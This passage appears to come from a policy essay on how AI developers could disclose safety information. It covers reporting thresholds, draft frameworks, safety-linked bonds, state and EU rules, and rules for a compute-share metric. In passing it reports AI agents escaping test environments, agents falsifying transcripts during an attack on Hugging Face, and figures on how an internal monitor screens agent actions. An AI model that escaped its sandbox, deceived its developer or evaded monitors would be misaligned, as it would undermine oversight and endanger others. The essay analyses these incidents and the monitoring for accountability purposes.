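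Rules for listed companies won't apply to OpenAI while it remains private. Before 2012, a large American company generally had to start filing public reports once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised this threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's income or wealth tests, and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. An investment vehicle can also pool money from many people and count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each vehicle and capping private fundraising at, for example, $1 billion over a company's lifetime. OpenAI passed that amount years ago. For AI developers, these changes may be the most important part of the proposal, because without them a company can avoid the new disclosure rules by not listing.

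### A framework that leaves the numbers to the company

In its July 2026 draft, Partnership on AI asks for a wider range of information, but its recommendations create no new duties. They follow the four-part structure of existing sustainability reports. The table applies this structure to a developer, using invented statements.

| Part | What the draft asks for | What a developer might publish |
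|---|---|---|
| Governance | The board's expertise and role; whether executives lose pay for breaking commitments | "The board's safety committee postponed one release this year" |
| Strategy | Exposure to high-risk uses; how contracts divide liability | "Defence and critical infrastructure provided 9% of revenue" |
| Risk management | How problems reach the board; people, budget and time for managing risk | "Staff must report any escape to the board within 24 hours" |
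| Metrics and targets | Incident reports, audit results, goals | "Agents escaped from four of two million test runs; our target is zero" |

The last row would be very useful, but a developer could follow the draft without publishing anything like it. Partnership on AI believes that metrics are at an early stage and that many AI risks don't suit numerical measurement. It also thinks that a number may not be material on its own and that readers often need both numbers and context.

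The Texas City refinery supports the point about context, because its record-low injury rate was correct but dangerously misleading. Nobody can honestly put a precise number on the chance of an AI catastrophe, either. But companies can count escapes, overdue safety checks and staged acts of sabotage that went undetected. If each company chooses what to count, careless ones will choose whatever makes them look good, and readers won't be able to compare two developers even if both have followed the draft in full. Requiring every company to report the same five or six counts, with room for explanation, would fix most of this, and companies could still describe the less measurable risks in prose.

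Partnership on AI also tells companies to leave out immaterial information, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. This is sensible advice for a 93-page list of risks, but it also gives companies a justification for omitting near misses they would rather not publish.

The draft could gain some legal force through European law. None of the main sustainability standards has a section on AI, but the European ones require a company to report on any material topic they don't cover. A company that judges AI safety to be material could use the draft to decide what to report. Each company would again decide for itself whether the topic is material.

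### Bonds with a safety target

A lender can tie a borrower's interest rate to a non-financial indicator. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first *sustainability-linked bond* in 2019, promising to pay a higher interest rate if it missed a target for renewable energy. Hundreds of other bonds and loans have followed, most often with a penalty of a quarter of a percentage point. An AI developer could issue a similar bond with a safety target, although none appears to have done so.

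The record of these bonds is mixed. Enel missed its 2023 target and paid the penalty. It emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour instead of the promised maximum of 148, partly because the Italian government had told power companies to burn more coal during a gas shortage. But Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found in 2022 that many issuers saved more from the lower initial interest rate than they would lose by missing the target. Also in 2022, Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia showed how issuers weaken the penalty by setting late target dates or keeping the right to repay early. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raised similar concerns about linked loans in 2023, including unambitious targets and conflicts of interest at banks.

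A safety-linked bond would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's existing bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade. Suppose Anthropic borrowed another $10 billion and promised to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if its monitoring caught less than 98% of staged sabotage. Missing the target would cost $25 million a year. Anthropic took in that $25 million every three and a half hours in the third quarter, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. The penalty would have to be four percentage points to match the $400 million in sales that a month's delay cost in an earlier example.

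The money would also go to the lenders, who would earn more when the company became less safe. This compensates them fairly for their extra risk but doesn't help the people whose systems the agents might enter. The penalty could instead go to a fund for victims, although lenders would then want a higher interest rate from the start.

Even with a weak penalty, such a bond could give outsiders a reliable figure. The bond market's voluntary principles call for a clearly defined measure and an independent check of the result at least once a year. A developer that followed them would have to decide in advance what counts as staged sabotage and what happens if it changes its monitoring. The developer would still have a reason to choose easy tests, so the contract should let the examiner design them.

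### What laws and promises already require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026.

| Rule | What the public sees | What only the government sees | Who checks |
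|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessment | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks of internal use | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same documents | Incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
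| EU code of practice | Summaries, where publication helps to assess or reduce risks | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in most cases |
| White House accord | No legal duty to publish | No legal duty to report | An external auditor and a board committee, as each company has promised |

These rules give governments much more information than investors. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without company names. An investor might learn that developers reported nine serious incidents, but not how many were Anthropic's. Insurers could use the total only to set an average premium for the industry.

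California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mainly covers cases in which somebody is killed or injured, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it only if the agents' conduct, including their falsified transcripts, counted as that kind of deception.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Grossman's argument that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller depends on a rule like this. But its $1 million penalty is very small compared with the $940 million that a good indicator was worth to a developer in the earlier example. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the underlying law. For Anthropic, whose revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September,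 that would be roughly $1 billion, enough to cancel the gain.

Developers object that detailed reports could help attackers or competitors. California lets them remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. This is a reasonable compromise because readers know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company had a good reason for the removal.

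Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much they help an investor or insurer will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the findings become public. If each developer hires its own auditor and publishes only a certificate, the system will resemble the one in Gujarat, where auditors passed most of the plants that were exceeding the pollution limit.

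The signatories of the White House accord promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as companies policing themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. A developer could make its promise more credible by naming the auditor, publishing the terms of the engagement and committing to release the auditor's conclusion, whatever it is.

### Turning 6% into a reportable figure

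Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains one of the few resource figures a developer has published. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. When computing served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

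Journalists gave three different accounts of a second figure, 12%. Soni described it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described it as the share of all research computing used for research that AI carries out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of computing went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. Soni's version is probably correct, since Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) agree with it. An investor who relied on either of the others would have misunderstood the company.

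To become a reportable figure, the 6% needs rules that another company could follow and an examiner could check. The table suggests some.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Safety work | Computing jobs whose main purpose is to test for, understand, prevent or detect serious harm from AI models. Staff record the purpose before the job starts. Jobs that serve safety and capability equally go on a separate line. |
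| Denominator | All chip-hours for training, experiments and tests, adjusted for the speed of the chips. It includes work by subsidiaries and contractors but not computing for customers. |
| Period | Every full quarter |
| Restatement | If a new definition or a corrected error changes the share by more than half a percentage point, the company recalculates the previous eight quarters and publishes the old and new figures together. |
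| Assurance | Limited in the first year and reasonable after that, by an examiner with at least AAL-2 access |

A developer's report might then read: "In the second quarter of 2027 we used 200 million chip-hours for research. Safety work took 12 million (6%), and another 10 million (5%) served safety and capability equally. Under our previous definition, the safety share would have been 6.8%." Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators will monitor measurements like these, so it may soon have someone who could check such a statement.

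The separate line for shared work matters because counting that work as safety could raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. Covering a full quarter matters because a single week can be unusual. Anthropic's sample week ended three days before it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations, and it later paused its riskier training environments too. If a company normally uses 100 units of computing for research, including six for safety, and then pauses 30 units of risky training, its safety share rises to 8.6% without any additional safety work, so the report should include chip-hours as well as the percentage.

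Investors can't tell from the published figures how much money this represents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and the sample week was typical, safety work would have cost about $540 million. The true figure must be lower because much of the computing served customers, but nobody outside the company can say how much lower.

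A developer could still raise the share of computing it reports as safety work in several ways, such as relabeling other work. Training a model to refuse rude requests makes it more polite but might pass as preventing harm. Moving eight million chip-hours of this training into the safety category would raise the share from 6% to 10%. An examiner who checked 60 randomly chosen jobs might miss this, because a few enormous jobs can use more computing than thousands of small ones. The examiner should instead make each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

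The company could also raise the share by running pointless safety tests. Repeating old tests for another eight million chip-hours at the end of the quarter would bring the share to 9.6%. At $3 per chip-hour this would cost $24 million, which is cheap if investors reward the higher number. All of those hours would meet the definition of safety work, so the examiner would have to ask what the company had learned from them.

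The developer could also raise the share to 7.5% by reclassifying 40 million chip-hours of experiments as work for customers, which would shrink the denominator. An examiner could catch this by comparing the company's total with its cloud bills, much as auditors compare reported sales with factory capacity, and then checking large jobs in the customer category.

Even an honest increase in the share of computing devoted to safety research may not make a developer safer. Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing, so a company could raise its share while dismissing its best safety researchers. This would be more likely if investors rewarded the percentage alone, an example of Goodhart's law. No one has shown that developers with a higher share have fewer incidents. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in badly configured test environments,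 and checking whether a test is connected to the internet takes almost no computing power.

Another figure from the same study relates more directly to those failures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system, which checked transcripts afterward, flagged about 100,000 a week, and humans looked at roughly 50. These figures include a measure of exposure, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Anthropic could provide an estimate by letting an outside examiner plant 1,000 harmful actions among the agents' real actions each quarter and publishing how many got through.
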